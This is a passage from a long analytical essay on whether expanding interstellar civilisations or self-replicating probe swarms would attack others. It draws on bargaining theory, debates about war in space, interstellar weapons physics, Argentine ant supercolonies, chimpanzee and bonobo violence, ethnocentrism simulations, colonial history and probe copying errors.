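An attacker must also consider civilisations it has not found. Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker must be confident of four things: that it has identified its target, that it will hit it, that it will destroy it, and that nobody else will respond. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, leaving a 19 per cent chance of punishment. If the punishment were as bad as the loss the attacker feared, that risk would raise *C* in the example from 5 to about 24, and the threshold from 0.14 to about 0.3.

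Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume the players know exactly who else is there. In Dam's own model, players can never be sure. An agent that wants to survive for as long as possible has located another agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Unseen agents may attack the first agent, help it or destroy the one it has found, possibly in response to its choice.

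In one example the located agent is a known aggressor whose attacks are 99 per cent reliable. The agent deciding what to do has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step when nobody attacks it, and its own strikes work 90 per cent of the time. Over three steps, counting those at whose start it is still there, striking gives it an average of 2.63 steps and doing nothing gives it 1.91. Striking is clearly better if nobody else is involved. Dam then calculates how likely it can be that someone else acts before this answer becomes unreliable. The limit is

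*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)),

where *m* is the advantage of striking, *a* is the chance of surviving an undisturbed step and *n* is the number of steps after the first. In the example it is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445. With 200 later steps it falls to 0.039, because unseen agents have much longer to make a difference.

A probability above this limit means that at least one possible belief about the unseen agents would make another choice better than striking. Striking could still be the right choice for an attacker with good reason to think that witnesses would not care. The result also applies to peaceful advice, since unseen agents might punish collaboration. Any case for striking or for holding back must therefore consider the unseen agents as well as the civilisation already found.

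Responses can also be hard to foresee. In another of Dam's examples, an agent's strike reveals it to a weak enemy, which then attacks. That attack makes a stronger enemy less likely to find the agent still there, so the stronger enemy goes elsewhere. The agent survives an average of 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

Jebari and Andrea Asker took a more hopeful view in a 2024 article, which Dam also discusses. They argued that finding one civilisation nearby would imply many more that we had not seen, and that something must be preventing them from attacking us. First contact would then be evidence that *p* is low. They left the mechanism open, but a newcomer's safety depends on it. A newcomer can relax a little if civilisations survive because each fears the others' response, but not if they survive by hiding well and the newcomer is visible to everyone.

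### Why rivals usually prefer a deal

A model in which each side can only strike or wait leaves out negotiation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should normally be a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose two civilisations, A and B, dispute 100 star systems. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 systems in the fighting. War is therefore worth 70 − 10 = 60 systems to A and 30 − 10 = 20 to B. Both would do better with any agreement that gives A between 60 and 80 systems. A more destructive war would widen this range.

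Fearon gave two main reasons why rational rivals might fail to find such an agreement. One is private information. Suppose B does not know whether A has a 70 or a 90 per cent chance of winning. An offer of 80 systems would satisfy A in either case and leave B with 20. An offer of 60 would leave B with 40 if A is weak. If A is strong, it would reject that offer and go to war, and B would expect to end up with nothing after its losses. B does better on average by offering 60 if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below 50 per cent. A strong A cannot prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

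This problem should be worse between strangers. Human governments can at least guess how other humans feel about casualties or humiliation. An alien mind might regard the loss of a billion copies of itself as trivial, or treat a warning shot as an unforgivable insult. Across 100 light years, a question and its answer take 200 years, and by then both sides' weapons may have changed. Even so, ignorance leads to war in this example only because B takes a gamble that a more cautious B would avoid by making the higher offer.

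Fearon's other answer is that rivals may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. For example, an old and a young civilisation might have 100 systems to divide in each of two periods. If they fought, the winner would hold all the systems from then on, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 systems. The old civilisation would win with a probability of 90 per cent now, but only 50 per cent in the second period. If it fights now, it expects 180 − 10 = 170. If it waits, it can get at most 100 systems now and 60 later, because the young civilisation would then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it would reject anything less. That total of 160 is less than 170, so the old civilisation attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave the old one 175 over the two periods, but the young one cannot prove that it will honour the deal once it is strong.

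This is a more exact form of Liu's premise about sudden leaps in technology. It is the strongest game-theoretic reason for strategic suppression, and it doesn't require either side to be mistaken about the other. Similarly, in a 2024 model by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy, which Dam summarises, a strong civilisation may attack a growing one if it expects to be overtaken and doesn't know what the other intends. The model favours attackers because strikes in it arrive instantly and every civilisation knows where the others are. Machines might be able to solve the commitment problem by showing each other their code, but each would need to know that the code it received was the code actually controlling the other machine, light years away.

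Bargaining theory also gives the amount of intolerance needed to cause a war. Suppose that A dislikes B's existence as much as it would dislike losing *v* systems, and would destroy B if it won. Peace is then worth less to A, but the two sides can still reach an agreement as long as 0.7*v* is no more than their combined losses from war. With losses of 10 each, A goes to war only if it would give up more than about 29 systems to be rid of B. Milder dislike makes A demand more in a settlement, but no settlement would satisfy an agent that cares only about eliminating different minds.

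### Torres and Ćirković on war in space

The same problems could arise among humanity's descendants. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Phil Torres argues that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. Natural selection and technological enhancement would divide settlers into many species, with different minds and ideologies. They would struggle to understand one another, and some might doubt that others were conscious at all. Each would arm itself out of mistrust, and its neighbours would see those defences as preparations for attack.

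Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to keep the peace, which Torres thinks impossible over interstellar distances. A message to Gliese 581, one of the nearer stars, takes about 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Torres also expects deterrence to fail, because a victim could not tell which of a vast number of possible enemies had attacked, and because defences have often lagged behind weapons. Without such a government or deterrence, a species would have reason to strike first even if it were otherwise peaceful.

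Differences between minds cause conflict here mainly by making trust difficult, which is strategic suppression again. Doubting that others can feel pain removes a reason not to attack them, but does not create a motive to attack. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument premise by premise. It also describes one of Torres's ideological scenarios, in which a colony decides to end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer, whether or not its mind resembles the colony's own.

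Danaher notes that the most defensible form of the argument is only that we could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He also thinks isolation would reduce the danger. Hobbes's trap requires rivals who compete for something, and colonies 200 light years apart that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. This reasoning is persuasive as long as empty systems remain plentiful and nobody has weapons that work at that distance, but the commitment problem remains if either condition could change.

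In his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and that minds which no longer reproduce biologically should leave them behind. But the old civilisation in the bargaining example attacks without any aggressive instinct. Ćirković also says that a machine devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would be more likely to fill the universe with its values. That is selection among non-biological minds, so it is hard to see why it could never favour aggression.

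Ćirković's practical arguments are stronger. Defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and concentrating their forces. Plunder would make little sense, because billions of undefended stars would remain even if settlers had occupied 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars. A weapon that could scatter the stars of the Milky Way would have to convert the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy, and would take tens of millions of years to work. A movement could spread its beliefs far more easily by radio or self-copying software than by sending an army. That would make absorption more likely than conquest, although he also expects resistance to such messages to improve.

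He adds that if diversity leads to war, it should be more dangerous on Earth, where enemies can reach one another, than across the galaxy. And if aliens exist and Torres is right about how spacefaring species behave, staying at home would leave humanity an easy target.

Ćirković thinks defence would lose its advantage if one side's technology were far ahead, which he considers very unlikely between human factions but possible between humans and aliens. The hegemonising swarm hypothesis is largely about that case. His reply gives good reasons to expect peace among equals, but much weaker reasons to think a young civilisation would be safe from an old one.

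### Attack and defence between stars

How large the defender's advantage is depends on the weapon, the distance and what the defender is trying to protect.

A laser gives no warning, because its light is the first sign of the attack. The difficulty is concentrating that light on a target. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) considers spinning black holes as power sources and argues that most methods of attack between galaxies fail at delivering the energy, not at producing it. A beam of wavelength λ from a transmitter of width *D* spreads to a width of roughly λ*d*/*D* at a distance *d*. For infrared light sent from the Andromeda galaxy, a transmitter 10,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about 2.4 million kilometres wide. This agrees with *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of intergalactic weapons, which puts the spread at millions of kilometres. (The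 critique is less reliable on projectiles, which it says would arrive before their own light. That is impossible.)

A larger transmitter would overcome the beam's spreading. An array of lasers as wide as the Earth's orbit could in principle focus the beam to about 80 kilometres. Its parts would have to stay aligned to within a fraction of a wavelength, and any gaps between them would send much of the energy elsewhere. These engineering problems are severe, but no known law of physics makes them unsolvable.

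Old information is a more basic limit. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second during those five million years, it can end up about a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position. Even at a distance of 10 light years, the same change could move it about 630,000 kilometres off course. Planets and stars cannot dodge like this, and their orbits are much easier to predict.

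Projectiles can steer towards a moving target but travel more slowly than light. If a defender sees the launch, the time it has to respond is the difference between the projectile's journey and that of the light:

| Distance | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 1,000 light years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

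The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. If the defender disables its steering a year before impact, a sideways push of about 0.2 metres per second is enough to make it miss an Earth-sized planet. The push takes far less energy than the launch did. An attacker can respond by sending many projectiles at once and hiding them until late in the flight.

Much faster ships would remove most of the warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so close to the speed of light that a year of its flight lasts less than an hour on board. Signals from the vessel would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. It could move less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in that year, but a defender would still have to predict its path very precisely. The paper concludes that civilisations moving at such speeds would have strong reasons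 to hide, or to eliminate potential enemies in advance. Accelerating each kilogram of the vessel would take more energy than humanity now uses in a year. That is little for a civilisation that can collect a star's output, but it would still need a way to stop the vessel.

Invaders that want to take over a system have to brake, which is likely to be visible, and they arrive with few supplies in a place where the defenders have all their industry. A self-replicating probe that lands unnoticed avoids these disadvantages. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* describes one that uses local material to build thousands of small weapons inside the defender's system. The attacker's long supply line then no longer matters, and the defender has to find every probe before it can multiply.

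These considerations favour an alert civilisation that has spread among many moving habitats and is fighting an equal. They do little to help one that lives on a single planet, cannot detect small probes and does not know that anyone is watching. If that is right, mature expanders would mostly keep what they reached first, and wars of conquest between them would be rare. But an expander that wanted to prevent a future rival would have a strong reason to act before a young civilisation became too difficult to attack.

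Speed also affects the value of surprise. *Hidden universal expansion*, a forum post about the aestivation hypothesis, argues that an expanding civilisation might conceal itself until it had surrounded everyone in its path, so that nobody could flee and later develop weapons against it. Faster expanders have less need for this, because they leave less of the region where the start of the expansion is already visible still unreached. The unreached share is 1 − (*v*/*c*)³, which is 27 per cent at 0.9c and 3 per cent at 0.99c.

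### Destroying one's own resources

A defender that cannot win might still make victory worthless by destroying its own resources. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* called this scorched-earth strategy the most effective defence, because it works against an opponent of any strength. Another argued that the rational reasons for war are to gain resources and to prevent a future competitor, and that a defender who can destroy its own resources while doing some damage to the attacker removes both reasons. Ćirković argues only that desperate defenders could easily destroy everything in their system except the star, which would leave nothing to plunder.

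A defender's threat to destroy what an attacker wants has to be large to work. Suppose a system is worth 100 to an attacker, who has a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting either way. The defender must be able to destroy more than 89 per cent of the system's value to make the attack unprofitable.

A defender using scorched earth may be able to deny an attacker factories, computers or living worlds. It is much harder to deny an attacker raw matter and energy, which are what a hegemonising swarm wants. Blowing up a planet leaves its atoms in orbit, where they may be easier to collect, and the star keeps shining.

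It also fails against an attacker that wants its victim gone. Another commenter pointed out that forcing a civilisation to destroy its own resources is a good way to prevent a future competitor. An attacker motivated by intolerance itself would be satisfied with the ruins for the same reason.

The defender must convince even looters that it would carry out the threat. Once it has lost, destroying what remains may leave its own people worse off than surrender. A defender could hand the decision to a machine that nobody can overrule, but an attacker could also commit to invading whatever the defender threatened. One commenter compared the result to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Across many encounters, some defenders would keep their systems and others would burn them.

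### Cooperation without contact

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different reason for restraint in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that reason in similar ways but will never meet or communicate. When one of them decides to respect the others' values, its decision is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding the same. Each can then expect the others to protect some of what it values in places it can never reach.

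Suppose that an expander would lose 1 unit of value by sparing inhabited worlds, and would gain 10 if distant agents did something equally valuable for it. Cooperating is worthwhile if choosing to do so raises the probability that they will cooperate too by more than 10 percentage points. By the same reasoning, even a paperclip maker might spare some living worlds because it expects distant agents to make some paperclips.

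The argument requires an agent to consider what its choice indicates about others as well as what it causes. Many decision theorists reject this, and an agent that considers only the effects of its actions would ignore the benefit.

The main weakness of this case for cooperation is that nobody knows how closely the decisions of very different minds are correlated. Two copies of the same program will make the same choice in the same situation, but a human and an alien machine might reason so differently that one's choice is almost no evidence of the other's. An expander would also have to guess what distant strangers value before it could do anything for them. The case therefore gives a swarm less reason to restrain itself towards unfamiliar minds, which most need that restraint, than towards agents that think as it does.

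## Human history and animal behaviour

Expanding populations have met strangers many times on Earth, and no one has observed such a meeting anywhere else. The people and animals involved all evolved by natural selection, so their behaviour is evidence about an alien machine only where the same causes would act on it.

### Argentine ants

The Argentine ant is probably the closest thing on Earth to a hegemonising swarm. It left South America more than a century ago, partly in ships' cargo, and has since invaded every other continent with a Mediterranean climate, where it displaces local insects. In the invaded regions it forms supercolonies, networks of separate nests whose workers mix freely.

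For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected ants from 33 sites along about 6,000 km of coast between Italy and the Atlantic side of Spain. They put one worker from each of two nests into a small vial for ten minutes. In 98 per cent of the trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility. The sites fell into two supercolonies, one with three sites in eastern Spain and the other with all the rest. Workers from the same supercolony never attacked each other, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. When workers from different supercolonies met, 235 of 241 trials ended in a death.

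Argentine ants recognise one another by the scent of a mixture of hydrocarbons on their bodies. In South Africa, *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* found the fiercest fighting between ants whose mixtures differed markedly. The response seems to be largely inherited. Giraud and her colleagues kept colonies under identical laboratory conditions for 18 months, by which time every worker had grown up there. When they repeated the tests, workers from different supercolonies still killed each other.

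The ants tell friend from enemy by scent and do not inherit a general sense of kinship. Nests in the main supercolony differed considerably in their genes, but genetically distant workers were no more hostile to each other than close ones. A worker accepts an unrelated ant from another country if the scent matches, but kills an ant from a nearby nest whose scent is different.

Giraud and colleagues proposed that selection had made the scents uniform. Where nests are crowded, a colony with a rare scent fights most of its neighbours, while colonies that share a common scent don't fight each other and raise more workers, so the rare scents disappear. Later work complicates this account. *Divide and conquer* attributes Europe's two supercolonies to separate introductions from different parts of South America. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals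 in the Invasive Argentine Ant*, found that the ants already form supercolonies in their native range, but only 25 to 500 metres across. The giant ones abroad may therefore be ordinary supercolonies that met no rival of equal strength.

The largest ant supercolony extends 6,000 km in Europe, 2,800 km in Australia and 1,000 km in California, where it may contain a trillion ants (Moffett 2019). The main populations of Europe, Japan and California do not fight one another and, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, probably descend from a single introduction.

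Climate and rival supercolonies limit a supercolony's spread. According to Jes Pedersen in ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution*, a supercolony can otherwise keep growing until it meets a geographical obstacle. There may also be a slower limit, because workers in a supercolony help to raise unrelated ants, and a mutant that takes this help without giving any back could spread. In South America, rivals eliminate supercolonies that carry such mutants. A supercolony with no rivals loses this protection, and a swarm that had destroyed all its competitors might likewise decay from within.

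The ants show one way a swarm could stay united over great distances. Its members can come to differ in most respects if they keep a common recognition signal and selection acts against any departure from it. But the ants have done this for little more than a century, and a swarm would have to do it for millions of years.

Argentine ants are weaker evidence of hostility to unfamiliar minds. Workers that fight each other to the death belong to the same species and have almost identical brains. The ants also protect some very different insects, including plant pests whose sugary waste they eat. They attack competitors and tolerate useful strangers, but a probe's designers could give it a different rule.

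### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees also kill members of other chimpanzee groups, and researchers disagreed for decades about why. Some thought killing had evolved as a way to gain food, territory or mates, while others blamed human interference, such as clearing forest or feeding the animals.

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, tested the two explanations with records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which researchers had observed 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred killings, the victim came from another community, although chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders. Attackers in these 62 cases typically outnumbered defenders by eight to one where the numbers on both sides were known.

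To explain why some communities killed more than others, Wilson and his colleagues compared 16 statistical models. The best used only the number of adult males and population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on three measures of human impact. The chimpanzees of Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed them, killed most often. Bossou, the site that people had changed most, had no recorded killings. The evidence against human interference is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause, because the best model's results depended on which data the team included. When they left out Ngogo, only density still had a clear effect, and when they added suspected killings, only the number of males did.

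A correlation with density does not prove that killers benefit. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours, and in 2009 they expanded their territory by 22 per cent, into an area where many of the victims had lived. Births rose from 15 in the three years before the expansion to 37 in the three years after. An infant's risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. The supply of fruit had not increased, so better fruit crops do not explain the change. The evidence comes from a single community, and Wood and colleagues note that some researchers still regard such killing as a product of human influence.

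The Ngogo community then split in two. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how its members began to polarise in 2015 and had formed separate groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers were the smaller group, with 10 mature males against about 30, according to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, said in UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) that the new group identities had overridden years of cooperation.

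These victims had groomed and patrolled with the chimpanzees that killed them, and no difference of language or belief divided the two sides. Killing therefore does not require unfamiliarity. Chimpanzees do sometimes attack other species of ape. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, report two encounters in Gabon in which large parties of chimpanzees killed infant gorillas. The paper discusses predation and competition as explanations, neither of which involves hostility to difference as such.

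Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but the two species treat their neighbours very differently. Wilson and his colleagues found one suspected killing among bonobos in 92 years of combined observation. For *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) followed 31 adults in two groups for two years and studied grooming, alliances and food sharing between the groups. When the groups met, they often fed, rested and travelled together, according to Popular Science's *Wild bonobos show surprising signs of cooperation between groups*.

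This is not because bonobos are gentle. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, compared 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species in aggression within groups. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* reports that females regularly join females from other groups in attacking males. *Origins of violence* found that primate species with more frequent mild aggression are not more likely to kill. How quarrelsome a civilisation is might therefore be a poor guide to whether it is safe to meet.

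Ecology may explain part of the contrast. Bonobos' food is more evenly distributed and they can travel in larger parties, so attackers seldom find a victim alone. *The founder sociality hypothesis* suggests that some of their tolerance goes back to the ancestors who crossed the Congo River and founded a new population. If so, settling new territory can make a population more tolerant.

Chimpanzee behaviour is most relevant to civilisations in showing how much low-risk opportunities matter. Chimpanzees kill when they greatly outnumber their victims, and an old civilisation would have a much larger advantage over a young one than eight to one. The comparison is weaker for the benefits of killing. Extra territory probably helped more infants survive at Ngogo, but a civilisation with the energy output of whole stars may gain almost nothing from one inhabited planet. It would then need another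 motive, such as fear of a future rival.

Human foragers and chimpanzees kill outsiders at similar rates, but *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that nobody can tell whether the two species inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor or developed it separately. Separate origins would be better evidence about aliens, because they would suggest that group-living animals often develop it.

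### Two models of hostility to outsiders

Simulations can show what makes hostility to outsiders spread. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod placed simple agents on a grid of 50 by 50 sites. Each agent has one of four colours, a rule for treating neighbours of its own colour and a rule for treating neighbours of other colours. Every round has four steps:

1. A new agent with random traits appears on an empty site.
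2. Each agent begins with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing and decides whether to help each of its neighbours. Giving help lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
3. Agents reproduce into empty neighbouring sites. Offspring inherit their parent's colour and rules, with occasional mutations.
4. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

After 2,000 rounds, about 76 per cent of the agents were ethnocentric, meaning that they helped only agents of their own colour. Without selection, the figure would have been 25 per cent.

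Suppose an agent at a border between colours has two neighbours of its own colour and two of another, all of them ethnocentric. If it is ethnocentric too, it gives help twice and receives it twice, so its chance of reproducing is 12 − 2 + 6 = 16 per cent. A "humanitarian" agent, which helps everyone, would have a 12 − 4 + 6 = 14 per cent chance. A selfish agent, which helps nobody, would do best at 18 per cent, but its offspring settle beside it and are usually selfish too. A selfish agent surrounded by others like it has only a 12 per cent chance, while an agent deep inside an ethnocentric patch has 12 − 4 + 12 = 20 per cent. Ethnocentric patches therefore expand at the expense of selfish ones.

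Agents in this model can refuse to help each other but cannot attack, so the result is evidence that favouritism can evolve but has no bearing on extermination. The result also depends on the setting. Max Hartshorn, Artem Kaznatcheev and Thomas Shultz found in *The Evolutionary Dominance of Ethnocentric Cooperation* (2013) that humanitarians can compete well at first, but ethnocentric agents overtake them as the grid fills up and groups come into contact. In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015), Andrew Bausch showed that small changes in where offspring settle can greatly alter the outcome, and that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. The crowding result suggests that favouritism would bring expanding civilisations little advantage while most star systems were empty, and more once they had run out of room.

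Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles included killing in the simulation they described in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). The simulated people live in small groups and inherit two traits, which determine whether they are altruistic and whether they are tolerant. Altruists accept losses to benefit their group. Tolerant people gain from peaceful exchange with outsiders, while "parochial" people are hostile to them and forgo those gains.

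In each generation, groups meet in pairs, and a meeting is more likely to turn hostile if the groups include many parochial people. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight. The two sides usually avoid war if they have similar numbers of fighters, but war is likely if one side is much stronger, and the winners' descendants then replace some of the losers. Survivors reproduce according to how well they have done, and some move to other groups.

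Within any group, a fighter does worse than a tolerant neighbour who contributes nothing, because the fighter makes sacrifices for others, misses out on trade and may die in battle. Fighters survive as a type only because groups with many of them take over groups with few. Altruism or parochialism alone would disappear because each leaves individuals worse off, but the two can spread together. In the simulations, populations usually consisted either mostly of tolerant, selfish people, with rare wars, or mostly of parochial altruists, with common wars.

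Choi and Bowles meant the model to represent early humans, so it matters how often early humans fought. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone killers committed more than half, and personal or family disputes were a much more common cause than war. In a 2014 extension of the model, Hannes Rusch separated attack from defence and found that altruism evolved more readily for defence. A population that evolved this way might fight bravely for its own territory but have little interest in anyone else's.

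Even if the model is right about humans, it has two stable outcomes, one of them peaceful. It also applies only where many competing groups vary, die and replace one another. Probes that all carry the same fixed instructions would not meet this condition, although their makers might have met it long before they built any probes.

### Colonial encounters

Orion's Arm lists the conquistadors in Central America and European colonisation among its loose examples of hegemonising swarms. But colonisers harmed the people they met for different reasons, and those reasons matter more to the hypothesis than whether colonisation counts as a swarm.

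In Tasmania the main reason was land. British settlement began in 1803, and in the 1820s sheep farmers took over the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. Aboriginal people fought back, the colony declared martial law in 1828, and by the mid-1830s violence, disease and hunger had reduced a population of several thousand to a few hundred at most. The colonists removed most of the survivors to a small island. They would probably have left Aboriginal people alone if they had had no use for the land. But once Aboriginal people resisted, the colonists also feared them, so a conflict over land became a campaign to suppress them.

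In 1519, Hernán Cortés was passing through the Mexican city of Cholula with a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand local allies when, he said, he discovered a plot to ambush them. His men gathered many of the inhabitants in a courtyard and attacked. By his own account, they killed more than 3,000 people in two hours. Historians disagree about whether the plot existed, and some suspect that his allies, who were enemies of Cholula, encouraged the massacre. The case fits the logic of a first strike between strangers who cannot check each other's intentions, but it also shows how easily an attacker can claim afterwards to have acted out of fear.

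Forced assimilation in Canada continued long after Indigenous peoples had ceased to be a military threat. From the 1880s the government funded boarding schools, mostly run by churches, which took about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families and punished many of them for speaking their own languages. Thousands of children died at the schools. Duncan Campbell Scott, the official in charge of Indian affairs, said in 1920 that the policy would continue until every Indian had been "absorbed into the body politic". Of these cases, this one comes closest to intolerance proper, but the government also had a material motive, because people who no longer counted as Indians would have no claim to reserve land or treaty payments.

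### Trade and treaty

Colonisers also traded with the people they met. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, relied on Indigenous trappers for its furs, so it had a strong reason to keep them alive and trading. Such trade is much older than European empires. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) cites evidence that people moved raw materials between distant communities at least 300,000 years ago. In California the inland Hupa exchanged acorns for dried seaweed from the coastal Yurok. The !Kung San of the Kalahari give gifts to people in other camps and expect something back much later, a custom that also secures help in bad years.

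Societies that trade food with their neighbours tend to have fewer conflicts with them, but some trading partners still go to war. Grueter quotes the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley's remark that many societies "tend to fight the people they marry". Scarcity can make groups more cooperative or more hostile. Neighbours may share water in a drought, but in experiments, unpredictable shortages have made groups more aggressive to outsiders.

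Trade protects the weaker side only while that side has something the stronger side cannot easily take or make. Indigenous trappers had skills and local knowledge that the company lacked. A young civilisation may have nothing comparable to offer an old one, except perhaps information about its own life and history, which the older civilisation might gather without asking.

Treaties also depend on the balance of power. In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, in which the British Crown promised to protect their possession of their lands. New Zealand then had about 2,000 European settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori. By about 1860 the settlers were as numerous as the Māori, and during the wars of that decade the government confiscated large areas of land. This is the commitment problem of bargaining theory with the roles reversed, because the newcomers made a promise when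 they were weak and broke it after they grew stronger.

### Whether human history is a guide to aliens

The geographer Jared Diamond warned against sending messages to aliens because they might treat humans as humans have treated unfamiliar peoples and other apes. He argued that they might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us". Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) quote his warning in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* and consider a much wider range of outcomes.

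Baum and his co-authors sort possible contacts into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. Aliens might share their science, fail to notice us, attack us or harm us by accident, for example by releasing an AI they could not control. They assign no probabilities and say that the large number of harmful scenarios does not mean that harm is likely. The list is therefore more useful for finding neglected possibilities than for estimating the danger.

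Parts of Diamond's analogy fail because the causes of harm in human history may not apply to aliens. European diseases killed huge numbers of people in the Americas because the microbes had adapted to human bodies. Alien microbes might be unable to infect us, although Baum and colleagues add that any that did might be devastating. Conquerors enslaved people because they needed labour, and a civilisation that can cross interstellar space should have machines for that. Displacement is easier to imagine, because a planet's matter and sunlight can be useful to any kind of mind.

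Historians know most about the visitors who stayed. The Chinese fleets that reached Africa went home without founding colonies, so a list of colonial encounters omits them and makes contact look more destructive than it usually was. The same bias would apply to contact in space, but it is less reassuring there because visitors who turn back cannot stop more aggressive ones from following them.

History counts against the idea that population growth forces a civilisation to expand. Scharf points out that Genghis Khan and the Roman, Russian and British empires don't seem to have expanded because they had run out of room. Already wealthy societies wanted more wealth and power. A civilisation with enough resources may therefore still expand, at least if its motives are like ours.

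Human examples may also lead us to overlook dangers that have no close precedent. Baum and his co-authors distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own civilisation, from universalist ones, who value something such as life or happiness equally wherever it occurs. Among humans, universalism usually favours peace, because people are similar enough that harming some of them rarely increases the total. Universalist aliens very different from us might calculate that our resources would support far more life or happiness without us, and so could destroy humanity without any prejudice against it.

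Aliens who valued a diversity of civilisations might attack us too, if they expected humanity to expand and destroy others. This would be strategic suppression to protect those other civilisations. Baum and his co-authors suggest that such aliens could notice our growth from the greenhouse gases in Earth's atmosphere, and might strike early because an expanding civilisation becomes harder to stop.

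Baum and his co-authors acknowledge that their scenarios may contain human biases, since they had only human experience to work from. For the same reason, reassuring examples, such as bonobos and the fur trade, are no better as samples of alien behaviour than frightening ones, such as chimpanzees and Cortés. A machine trained on records of its makers' history would be a partial exception, because it could acquire their biases without sharing their evolution. Researchers have investigated this possibility in experiments on group bias in language models.

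## Simulations of replicating populations

A swarm of machines would depend on copying, just as much of the behaviour of ants and chimpanzees depends on genes copied over millions of generations. Putting one probe at every star in the Milky Way would take at least a hundred billion copies, and small changes could build up as the probes were copied. The swarm might stay the same, split into rival lineages or break down.

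Fear of such changes led Carl Sagan and William Newman to think that prudent civilisations would neither build replicators nor tolerate them. According to Wiley, they worried that a mutated probe might wipe out its makers or ignore every limit on its reproduction. Ellery attributes to them a figure of about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, which would then start to eat one another. The population would have to slightly more than double in each generation to reach that number, but matter would run out sooner. If 10⁴⁷ probes shared the entire mass of the Milky Way, including dark matter, each would weigh about a fiftieth of a gram.

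In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) doubts that a ban on replicators would hold, since a few individuals could build a fleet illegally. The swarm's fate would then depend on what happened to the probes after their release.

### Copying errors

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that copying errors stop every swarm near its starting point. The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so a faulty ribosome helps to build faulty successors. If ribosomes are not accurate enough, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a certain accuracy, the error rate settles at a steady level, as it does in living cells.

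A probe's machines would also build their own successors. In Kowald's model, the condition of a probe after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *qⁿ*,

where *q* is the fraction of its function that each copy keeps. The time it needs to build the next generation is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *m*),

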